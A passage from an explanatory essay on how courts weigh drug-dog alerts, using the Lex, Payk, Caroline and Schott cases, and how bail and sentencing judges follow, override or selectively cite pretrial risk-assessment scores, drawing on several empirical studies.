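| The seven vehicles without an alert | Chance of drugs before the sniff | Chance after an alert | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None held drugs | 55.3% | 59.5% | 1.19 |
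| They held drugs as often as the rest | 59.5% | 59.5% | 1 |
| All held drugs | 62.3% | 59.5% | 0.89 |

Even in the first row, which is the most favourable to Lex, his alert multiplies the chance of a find by only 1.08.

As with any detector, a dog's alert can multiply the chance of a find by at most 1 divided by the alert rate. This is because the chance of a find after an alert, divided by the chance before it, equals the share of drug-carrying cars that draw an alert divided by the share of all cars that do, and the first share cannot exceed 1. If a dog alerts on a fifth of cars, an alert could multiply the chance by up to five. At the 99% alert rate that Fulmer described to NPR, it could multiply the chance by at most 1.01.

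Officers in Bloomington found drugs in 55% of the vehicles they called Lex, a drug dog, to check. Drugs are surely less common than that in ordinary traffic, so the officers had done nearly all the sorting by choosing which vehicles he checked. The head of the institute that trained Lex offered this as a defence. He disliked the high alert rate, about 93%, but felt "more comfortable" knowing that officers called Lex only when they already suspected drugs. Selection can produce a high alert rate without any cueing, but it fully explains this one only if about 93% of the vehicles contained drugs or their residue, far more than the 55% in which officers found drugs.

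Residual odour could explain that gap, in which case Lex made no errors. His alert would still have added almost nothing, because nearly every vehicle he sniffed would have smelled of drugs. This limit on what an alert could add depends only on how often he alerted, and it doesn't show that he had a poor sense of smell. If officers had sent him to cars that nobody suspected, he might have alerted far less often, and each alert could have been much more informative.

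Lex's handler rewarded him with a rubber hose stuffed with a sock every time he alerted in the field, before anyone knew whether the alert was correct. Wood called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection", since a dog that wants the hose has an incentive to alert every time. In 2012, well after the stop, Lex spent two weeks out of the field because he had failed two simulated vehicle searches.

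Wood and her colleagues nevertheless upheld the search. The trial judge had heard both sides' experts and believed the government's, and appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. Probable cause also does not require a better-than-even chance, and the dog's field rate of 59.5% was better than even. Other appeal courts had accepted dogs with field rates of 57% and 43%. Wood warned against "a race to the bottom" and said that courts might suppress evidence if police did not improve their dogs.

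If the legal test is only how likely the search was to find drugs, Wood's result is reasonable, because it does not matter whether that probability came from the officers or the dog. But the government had conceded that the police lacked probable cause without the alert. If that was right, an alert that raised the chance of a find by at most about four percentage points on average made an unlawful search lawful. Wood suspected that the government had conceded too much. Bentley had changed his story, a spare tyre was lying on the back seat, and he was carrying far more cash than he had admitted. If those facts justified the search, a judge could have assessed them directly, without treating the alert as decisive.

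### Seven alerts in Idaho

In January 2026, the Idaho Supreme Court considered the case of Joshua Barritt, whom Deputy Stephen Craig had stopped in May 2023 for speeding and changing lanes without signalling. While another officer took over the citation, Craig's dog, Payk, alerted near the driver's door, and Craig found methamphetamine in the car. Unlike Wheetley, Craig recorded every deployment, and the trial court ordered the state to hand over the police reports for a fifteen-day period. *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (Brody, 2026) reports that Payk alerted seven times in that period, including on Barritt's car, and that officers found drugs or related evidence three times. Craig testified that Payk had not alerted on two other occasions.

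Barritt argued that Payk's alert could not supply probable cause because only 43% of the dog's alerts had led to a find. That figure comes from three finds in seven alerts, far too few to settle how good Payk was. A standard 95% confidence interval for his long-run hit rate runs from about 10% to 82%, so he could have been much worse than Lex or much better. The 43% also includes the find in Barritt's own car. When Craig decided to search it, the record for those days stood at two finds in six alerts.

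If the nine deployments were typical, at least a third of the vehicles contained something to find, and an alert could multiply the chance of finding it by at most 9/7, or 1.29. An alert could therefore be more informative here than in Bentley's case, but one more sniff, whatever its result, would change the figure noticeably.

Craig had an explanation for each of the four empty searches:

- In one car, he could smell marijuana himself.
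- In another, there were several air fresheners, and the driver had a significant history of marijuana use.
- The third driver said that a brother who used the car smoked marijuana.
- In the fourth case interviews yielded nothing, but a search of local records led Craig to conclude that the occupants had "a long drug history".

The trial judge found these explanations very convincing, but they are not equally strong. The smell in the first car and the driver's statement in the third are evidence about the car itself. In the other two cases, Craig relied at least partly on what the occupants had done in the past, which is also the kind of information that makes an officer suspicious in the first place. The officer is then using the suspicion to support the alert and the alert to justify acting on the suspicion.

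Regular drug users may well leave a smell in their cars, so Craig could have been right every time. But he told the court that he did not count a search that found no drugs as a "bad alert", even when the occupants were uncooperative and he could learn nothing from them, so no search could count against Payk. A fairer test would compare the occupants of cars on which Payk alerted with the occupants of cars on which he did not. If both groups had similar drug histories, those histories would not explain his alerts.

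Brody and the other justices unanimously upheld the search. They regarded the case as almost the same as Harris's, because Barritt had attacked only Payk's field record, not the dog's certification or handling, or whether it had really alerted. Craig testified that to be certified, Payk had to find everything in a controlled test with no false alerts. Every certified dog has therefore scored 100%, so the score cannot show whether Payk was better or worse than the others.

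Brody contrasted this with a 2023 Idaho case, *State v. Pendleton*, in which video of a dog called Edo suggested that he might have been performing just to get a treat. An expert supported that reading. The trial court ordered the state to produce four months of Edo's field records with video of every sniff, and the Idaho Supreme Court approved. Under these two rulings, a low hit rate alone does little to help a defendant, but a suspicious video can give the defendant access to the full record. If the handler cued the dog too subtly for the camera to catch, the defendant may never get that access.

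### Who can say that the dog alerted

A court must also establish that the dog alerted, and it usually relies on the handler for this. In *United States v. Burgess*, a February 2026 federal case in southern Florida, the handler did not describe an alert. The only testimony came from the officer who searched the car. He had overheard the handler say "you're good" and took this to mean he could go ahead, but it could equally have meant that there were no drugs or that the dog had done well.

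Body-camera footage showed a sniff of less than thirty seconds, which began after the handler said "let's go find dope". The dog jumped up at the front and back windows, but no witness identified this as its trained response. The court held that the government had not proved a reliable alert and that the evidence should therefore be suppressed. It did not find that the handler had cued the dog or that anyone had lied. The problem was that the handler's reading of the dog had reached the court only through another officer's interpretation of two words.

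A handler who does testify can establish an alert from much less visible behaviour. In August 2025, Chief Judge Decker (2025) decided a question new to Virginia's courts in *Tecquin Darkeem Moore v. Commonwealth of Virginia*. In 2022, Deputy Matthew Reynolds had led his dog, Caroline, twice around Moore's car. Caroline was trained to freeze or sit when she located a drug, but she did neither. Reynolds instead noticed that she breathed rapidly at the front of the car on each lap and turned her head at a rear door. He counted these as three changes in behaviour, which by his training meant she had smelled drugs. Officers found several drugs in a sunglasses compartment high in the middle of the car, which Reynolds thought was too far away for Caroline to pinpoint.

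Decker held that a handler's testimony about a drug dog's untrained behaviour can provide probable cause if the trial judge finds it credible. She cited similar rulings from Idaho, Maryland and several federal appeal courts, and noted that weaker evidence of this kind might not be enough in another case.

Untrained behaviour can probably be informative. In DeChant's videos, professional dogs sniffed for longer at targets their teams went on to miss. In Caroline's case, the prosecution produced records of eight training sessions in which she had correctly signalled drugs without a final response. Reynolds added that Caroline had never shown these changes in behaviour in training when a car contained no drugs.

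Anyone can see a dog sit, but Reynolds said that other officers generally would not recognise the changes in the dog's behaviour that he relied on. The more the evidence depends on interpretation, the more a handler's expectations can affect it. Police had followed the car after one of its occupants met a person under surveillance for possible drug trafficking, although it is unclear from Decker how much of this Reynolds knew. The trial judge found no reason for him to slant his testimony, but an honest handler can still see what he expects to see. The judge also checked his account against body-camera footage and found it consistent. A stronger check would be to show the footage to another trained handler who did not know what the search had found.

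Moore did not contest Caroline's ability or the deputy's expertise, so nobody examined either closely. Her annual certification involved five to seven vehicles, and a single false alert meant failure. An unreliable dog could pass a test this short by luck. If four of the vehicles contained no drugs, a dog that falsely alerted on one such vehicle in five would have a 41% chance of making no false alerts.

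### Body cameras and the Schott lawsuit

Until recently, a driver who believed a handler had prompted a dog to alert had little evidence beyond his own word. *Courts have long seen K-9 dogs as impartial*, a 2023 NPR story carried by Connecticut Public, describes how body cameras have changed that. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who now testifies as an expert, said legal challenges based on close-up video had multiplied. He hoped they would push more police units towards double-blind testing.

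In March 2022, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. Deputies already suspected him. *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) recounts that they had received a tip, based partly on Schott's route, through a WhatsApp group, in an operation that used licence-plate cameras across the state. Deputy Joel Babb knew the tip's source only as "Kiki".

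Schott refused a search, and Babb called for a dog. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) describes body-camera footage in which the handler, reflected in the truck, gestures upwards towards the dog, which jumps up and puts its paws on the vehicle. The handler recorded a positive alert. Deputies searched for about 40 minutes and found nothing illegal. According to Schott's lawsuit, Babb told him that this is what happens "nine times out of ten". That would imply a hit rate of about one in ten, far below those of Lex and Payk, but it was a passing remark about searches in general.

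Falco told NPR that the gesture looked like the command to sit and that the handler had no reason to make it there. Other trainers thought there could be an innocent explanation. The dog jumped, which counts against Falco's interpretation. The video also can't show whether the dog would have alerted anyway, or whether the handler knew he was making the gesture. A camera on a handler's chest mostly films the dog, but in this case the truck reflected the handler. Even so, the camera would probably have missed slight changes of posture and expression like those that guided Clever Hans.

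Deputies later wrote in their reports that they had found traces of drugs, which would have supported the alert. According to the account Charles quotes, their body cameras recorded no such evidence.

On 28 September 2026 a federal jury took about three hours to find Bexar County liable for violating Schott's constitutional rights and awarded him $76. Reason's summary of the case states that officers faked the alert, but the verdict does not establish that. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott's dashcam had recorded him staying in his lane.

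## Bail judges who override risk scores

A judge has little chance to influence a pretrial risk score, because a court employee usually calculates it before the judge considers the case, but the judge can override the recommendation that comes with it. Some American courts record both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers can count overrides across thousands of cases and, with more effort, estimate whether the overrides made decisions better or worse.

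A bail judge starts as a reader who relies on a risk score that someone else produced. When she explains her decision to a defendant, an appeal court or the voters, she takes on the operator's role and can choose whether to mention the score.

### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides how the defendant will await trial. She can release him on his own *recognizance* (a promise to return to court) or add conditions such as regular check-ins. She can also set money bail, which keeps him in jail unless he pays, or order him held without bail.

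A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on such tools and find that most rely on conventional statistics rather than machine learning. They cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who later misbehaves than to one who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5. The tools are clearly better than chance, but a well-informed judge has plenty of room to improve on them.

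*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and probation status. It then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest.

A separate rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The tool recommends detention for anyone with a score of 6 on the new-arrest scale, about 16% of defendants, and release, with or without check-ins, for everyone else.

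The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and information that the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and any concerns the pretrial officer has. Judges in this city generally decide from the report before the hearing, which is by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. They may override the recommendation for any reason, although the law allows them to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests.

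### How to grade an override

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Defendants stayed in jail in 12% of the cases where the risk tool recommended release, and went free in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention. The tool recommended release much more often than detention, so in 1,000 typical cases judges would override it about 100 times to detain a defendant and about 85 times to release one.

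Judges may not have intended some of the overrides towards jail. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they did not pay their bail, so a judge who set bail she expected a defendant to be able to pay would appear to have overridden the tool if he could not.

It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, partly because a judge may override the tool when she is willing to accept more risk than its designers. Such an override doesn't show how well she predicts behaviour. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have misbehaved if released.

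The other problem is that some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offence outside, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that jailed defendants would all have behaved well or all have misbehaved.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's shift system, which assigns judges to cases almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Their method works as follows:

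1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. Since the judges see similar defendants, the true misconduct rate in this group should be about the same for every judge.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of the group she released and what share of those she released then misbehaved.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. At that point nobody is in jail and no outcomes are missing, so the line gives the misconduct rate for the whole group.
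4. Repeat this for other cut-offs to find the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at each release rate.
5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, and correct the overall results for chance variation.

Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of a group, and 12%, 13% and 13.5% of the people they release misbehave. Extending the line through these points gives a rate of 14% if everyone is released. In the real data, the estimate was 13.8% for defendants the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

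The method depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released a large share of defendants, so the researchers had to extend it only a little. They also tried a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The method measures a judge's whole pattern of releases and doesn't show whether she was right to override the tool in a particular case.

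### The 90% and the 10%

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error from a little under 80% to 100%. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This result is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. The paper adds that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. The number of defendants who misbehaved would still have risen, because judges released only about 83% of them. Roughly 132 of every 1,000 defendants were released and misbehaved, compared with about 147 if all 1,000 had been released.

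The results were similar whether the study counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. Judges' poor performance therefore does not appear to come from caring more about violence than about missed court dates. When the study weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The other 10% of judges, only about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm, and the margin of error includes the possibility that almost none did. The best evidence that some judges really are more skilled comes from splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for noise.

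Angelova and colleagues had to define "good" loosely to study what good judges do differently. Their "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it may include some who did worse. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate about 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the remaining judges' rate was 3.5 points higher.

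High-skill and low-skill judges did not differ significantly in how often they overrode the tool. The two groups released similar shares of defendants at each score and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have.

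The researchers found several differences of that kind:

- Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, which did little to predict misconduct. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict it.
- At the same risk score, low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. High-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
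- Low-skill judges released fewer people in the shifts after an unrelated defendant, free before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while that of high-skill judges hardly changed.

The last difference is especially revealing because the violent arrest gave almost no information about the next defendants. Across all judges, the drop in releases was concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points, and it did not measurably reduce misconduct among those released.

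Some of the high-skill judges' advantage could come from the conditions they set. If drug treatment prevents new arrests, the defendants of a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. That would still be a good reason to let her make the decision, but the city could also get some of the benefit by having the tool recommend treatment.

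A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with the court records. High-skill judges said they gave more weight than other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, and less to race. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not significantly predict who was in that group.

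These results count against overrides by most judges but support them for some. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would probably reduce misconduct overall in this city, but it would prevent the best judges from using what they know. High-skill judges were more accurate and also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release between defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

### Kentucky changes the advice but not the score

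A recommendation could influence judges by giving them information about the defendant. It could also make one choice easier to defend, or simply easier to make. These effects are hard to separate because courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together.

Kentucky introduced risk scores and release recommendations at different times. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout this period, court employees used the same checklist to give each defendant between 0 and 24 points. They then telephoned a judge and could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact number of points. In June 2011 a new state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high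 risk.

The recommendation against money bail applied to about 90% of cases, but judges had previously spared only 32% of defendants from it. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from the initial 31%. Judges still did not follow the recommendation in more than half of the cases.

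The 50% figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. This had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the risk level for the first time. To account for this, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-offs, where one extra point on the checklist changed the label.

| Points compared | What differs after June 2011 | Gap in release without money bail, before | Gap after |
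|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | Risk label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 and 6 | Risk label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points when the recommendation took effect. At the lower cut-off, defendants on both sides received the recommendation, so the gap there depends only on how judges responded to the labels. That gap was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges already considered the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is an increase of roughly 30–40%, because only 16% of defendants just above the upper cut-off avoided money bail.

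That range reflects uncertainty about who had been using the labels, but not sampling error. The gaps from before the law are imprecise because they are based on less than three months of data. Albright therefore also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low-risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

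Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a released defendant's crime if they can say they followed the state's recommendation. A judge may therefore spare a defendant money bail even though her prediction about him has not changed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model allows for the same kind of effect.

Other explanations fit the same data. Some judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason. The study separates the recommendation from the information in the score, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from judges using the recommendation as cover and how much from being nudged by it. Albright also notes that US immigration authorities changed their detention tool's predictions and recommendations at the same time, so the effects of the two changes on the resulting fall in releases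 can't be separated.

### The effect fades

In Kentucky, the rate of release without bail rose 13 points in the months after the law, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in the Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Albright's data end in mid-2013, so the two studies are compatible. But cover alone doesn't easily explain the fade, since the law should have continued to protect judges who followed it. Perhaps judges learned that overriding the recommendation had few consequences for them, or stopped paying attention to it as it became routine. Later changes to the tool may also have contributed, since the version of the checklist that Albright studied was in use only until June 2013.

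Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies and concluded that the effects of risk assessment tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Virginia judges receive risk assessments when sentencing, but they have varied widely in how they use them and disagree about their value. Albright cites later work by Stevenson and Doleac as evidence that judges respond to algorithms differently depending on the defendant's age.

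Overrides are harder to evaluate at sentencing than at a bail hearing. When sentencing, a judge may legally consider blame and punishment as well as risk. If she gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score, she may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think his youth makes him less culpable. It would then be a mistake to count her decision as a failed prediction.

### New York City judges

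*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts whether people will attend all their court dates. It does not predict new crimes, because New York law bars judges from setting bail or detaining someone for seeming dangerous.

The tool can recommend release on recognizance, recommend against it, or advise the judge to consider all options. It recommended release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies, but judges often did not follow that recommendation.

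| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges granted it, all cases | Judges granted it when recommended | Judges withheld it when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always agreed when the tool recommended against release on recognizance, but often disagreed when it recommended release. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended releasing, judges set bail or ordered detention for 41% and imposed supervision on another 29%.

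These rates look much worse than the 12% of release recommendations that judges overrode in the mid-Atlantic city, partly because the two studies define agreement differently. Angelova and colleagues counted any release as agreement, even if the defendant had to pay for it, while Goh and colleagues counted only release on recognizance. If supervised release also counted in New York, the agreement rate for violent felonies would rise from 30% to 59%.

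Judges matched 83% of the tool's release recommendations for misdemeanours, but this does not show that they were following the tool. They granted release on recognizance in 78% of all misdemeanour cases, so they would have matched 78% of the recommendations by choosing cases at random. For nonviolent felonies, Bronx judges matched 72% of release recommendations, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, so they may have been more lenient whether or not they looked at it.

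The tool recommended release for almost identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (77–78%), but judges followed those recommendations for 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. They set bail for 44% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants whom the tool recommended releasing.

Part of the gap arose because judges gave extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool already took into account. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for these and other factors, Black defendants were still 9 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released when the tool recommended it. The researchers do not treat this as proof of overt bias, because they had only broad categories of charges and some of the remaining gap could reflect differences within those categories. For example,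 judges followed 48% of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving assault, but only 11% in those involving firearms or other weapons.

Goh and colleagues argue that judges were often too strict, because 90% of the released defendants whom the tool had recommended for release attended every court date. Among those charged with violent felonies, the figure was 92%. This is strong evidence that many such defendants return to court, but it covers only those who were released. Those whom judges kept in jail might have been less likely to return, a problem that Angelova and colleagues also had to address. The New York study shows how often judges departed from the tool and in which direction, but it did not measure whether doing so improved court attendance.

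### Closer adherence

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, RAND, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges with high adherence released more than three times as many defendants as those with low adherence. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where adherence was higher.

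Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the low-adherence judges followed the tool more often, they could release more people and reduce racial gaps without affecting public safety. The study compared everyone assigned to each group of judges, not only the people released, so its result is not affected by the missing outcomes in the New York figures. The comparison is valid only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants. The estimate is also an average, and a rule requiring adherence would bind even the minority of judges who improve on the tool.

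Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's 30–40% is consistent with this because it applies to defendants near a cut-off in the first two years of a law intended to change judges' behaviour sharply. In absolute terms it is about five or six extra people per hundred, and the broader gain in Kentucky later shrank. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that an accurate tool may change little if judges routinely disregard it, and that evidence on when overrides help is still limited.

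### What an override record leaves out

Researchers with a record of recommendations, decisions and outcomes can identify who departs from a tool and in which direction. If cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can also estimate how well those departures work on average. But the record does not contain the judge's motive. When a New York judge sets bail in a gun case, the entry would be the same whether she thinks the defendant will flee, fears that he will shoot someone (which the law does not allow her to consider), or fears the headlines if he does.

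Agreement is even harder to interpret. Goh and colleagues say they cannot tell whether judges considered the recommendations at all, since a judge who weighs similar facts will often reach the same answer independently. The data from the mid-Atlantic city give a rough idea of how often this happens. When the new-arrest score rose from 5 to 6 and the recommendation changed from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. If no judge reacted by doing the opposite of what the tool advised, about 86 in 100 defendants near that cut-off would have had the same outcome under either recommendation, including many whose judges agreed with the tool.

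Kentucky required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. The records would therefore look the same whether the recommendation persuaded a judge to release someone or the judge had already decided to do so. Interviews can reveal some of the missing reasons. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, judges' own accounts suggest that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

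## When judges cite a risk score and when they pass over it

Between July 2022 and July 2023, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges then assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts, in the Midwest.

Esthappan found that the same judge would often rely on a risk score in one case and disregard it in another. Esthappan had expected some judges to welcome the scores and others to dismiss them.

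### Caseload, law and politics

Esthappan attributes this switching to three pressures on judges, one of which is caseload. Court staff said hearings took from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said that when he sees a high score, he looks for what produced it and decides whether he agrees. But if he has rushed into court without preparing, he skips that check and relies on the number to guess what the prosecutor will ask for. This is closer to automation bias than to citing a score to justify a decision he has already made.

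Judges also have two competing legal duties, to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions that will do so. Judge Garcia told Esthappan that she disregards scores that seem to overstate or understate the danger, and complained in particular that the tool ignores guns with extended magazines. Months later, Esthappan watched her hear a case involving such a weapon. The public defender argued for release, citing the defendant's low score. Garcia interrupted to order detention and said that the charge outweighed the score. She overrode the score openly, since everyone in the room heard the score, her departure from it and her reason.

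Politics matters because a release that goes wrong can end up in the news, while judges saw no comparable public consequences for needless detention. Judges in two of the four courts also stood for re-election. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted that he sometimes uses the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall says that a risk assessment guides the court and his job is to set a bond based on the law and the score.

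Esthappan emphasises punitive uses of the scores, but Hall's remark, the study's plainest admission of using a score as cover, is about leniency. Judges can protect themselves by citing a low score when they want to release someone or a high score when they want to jail them.

If the low score helped persuade Hall to release the defendant, he gave the victims a true reason that was also convenient. But he misled them if he would have released the defendant whatever the score was, because he presented his own judgment as a result of the score. He may not always know whether a score changed his decision.

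Judge Miller's advice is also ambiguous. Miller said that a judge who is going to release someone on recognizance should listen to the tool, because it draws on far more data than the judge's gut, but that otherwise a judge sometimes needs to depart from it. Taken literally, this means deciding first and consulting the tool afterwards. Esthappan interprets it as using the seriousness of the charge to decide when to trust the score, which could be sensible if the tool handles serious charges badly.

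### "Guided by" and "despite"

Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with some version of "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was politically awkward, judges habitually said "despite the", then the score, then a few perfunctory words about the morals of the case.

A judge who opens with the first phrase has not yet decided anything, so she lends the tool's authority to all of that day's decisions, including those in which she later rejects its advice.

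The phrase "despite the low score" complicates Esthappan's conclusion that judges ignored scores when they were politically unhelpful, because a judge who says it makes her override public, even if she explains it badly. Pretrial officers, the court employees who prepare the scores, also present them at the hearing, so the judge could not easily conceal a score from the defendant. She can still treat a score as authoritative in one case and disregard it in the next, and nobody who hears only one of those cases will notice the inconsistency.

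### Counting citations

The interviews show that some judges use scores this way, but not how many do or how often. The evidence is mostly judges' own accounts. Esthappan chose the four courts partly for convenience, observed only one of them, and did not count how often judges cited scores they agreed with and how often they cited scores they disagreed with. Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts as a next step.

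Such an analysis would match each transcript to the tool's recommendation and record whether the judge mentioned the score when she gave her reasons. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings judges followed the recommendation 700 times and cited the score 450 times:

| | Cited when following (of 700) | Cited when departing (of 300) | Share of citing decisions that agree with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even citation | 315 (45%) | 135 (45%) | 70% |
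| Selective citation | 420 (60%) | 30 (10%) | 93% |

In the second row, anyone who reads only the decisions that mention the score will think judges almost always follow it. A count of citations should leave out the standard opening statement, which would otherwise make nearly every decision look like a citation, and include every mention where the judge rules "despite" the score. It should also separate releases from detentions, to test whether judges cite scores more often to justify harsher decisions.

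Judges who cite a risk score more often when they agree with it aren't necessarily using it to justify a decision they had already made. The score may have persuaded them, which would be a good reason to mention it. However, departing from a recommendation calls for more explanation than following one, so candid judges might cite the score more often when they disagree with it.

A better test would look at defendants just above the cut-off for a detention recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, crossing that cut-off changed the outcome for about 14 defendants in 100. Suppose judges there cited the recommendation as a reason for detention in 40 of every 100 cases just above the cut-off. If no judge reacts to a recommendation by doing the opposite, the recommendation can have changed the outcome in at most about 14 of those 40 cases. In the other 26 or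 more, the judge would have detained the defendant anyway. Some of those judges might still have relied on the score, which is also high just below the cut-off, but they could not truthfully say that the recommendation changed their decision.

### The sentencing tool that Pennsylvania judges ignored

A judge who never looks at a risk score cannot cite it selectively. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool the state had introduced in July 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall it ever changing what they did. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One refused to believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

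The tool gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points, based on facts such as age and prior convictions, but the judge does not see them. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission replaced the score on the form with a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, which might help identify people suited to an alternative sentence.

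Most of the judges had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Many judges distrusted risk tools to some extent, but Pruss found that this distrust was usually a secondary reason for ignoring this tool. Some who ignored it were enthusiastic about other risk tools.

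Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most of their colleagues, which makes their lack of interest more striking. Pruss also discloses having campaigned against such technology. But the commission's own statistics are consistent with that lack of interest, since the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced.

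The Pennsylvania tool was also nearly useless for defending a sentence, because it gave the same label to both the safest and the most dangerous defendants. One judge still worried that colleagues would take the label as a sign of danger. Hall, by contrast, had a score that he could quote to a victim. This may partly explain why bail judges use their scores and the Pennsylvania judges did not, but the two groups also differed in how much time they had, how much they knew about the defendant and what they were deciding.

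### Scores adjusted before they reach the judge

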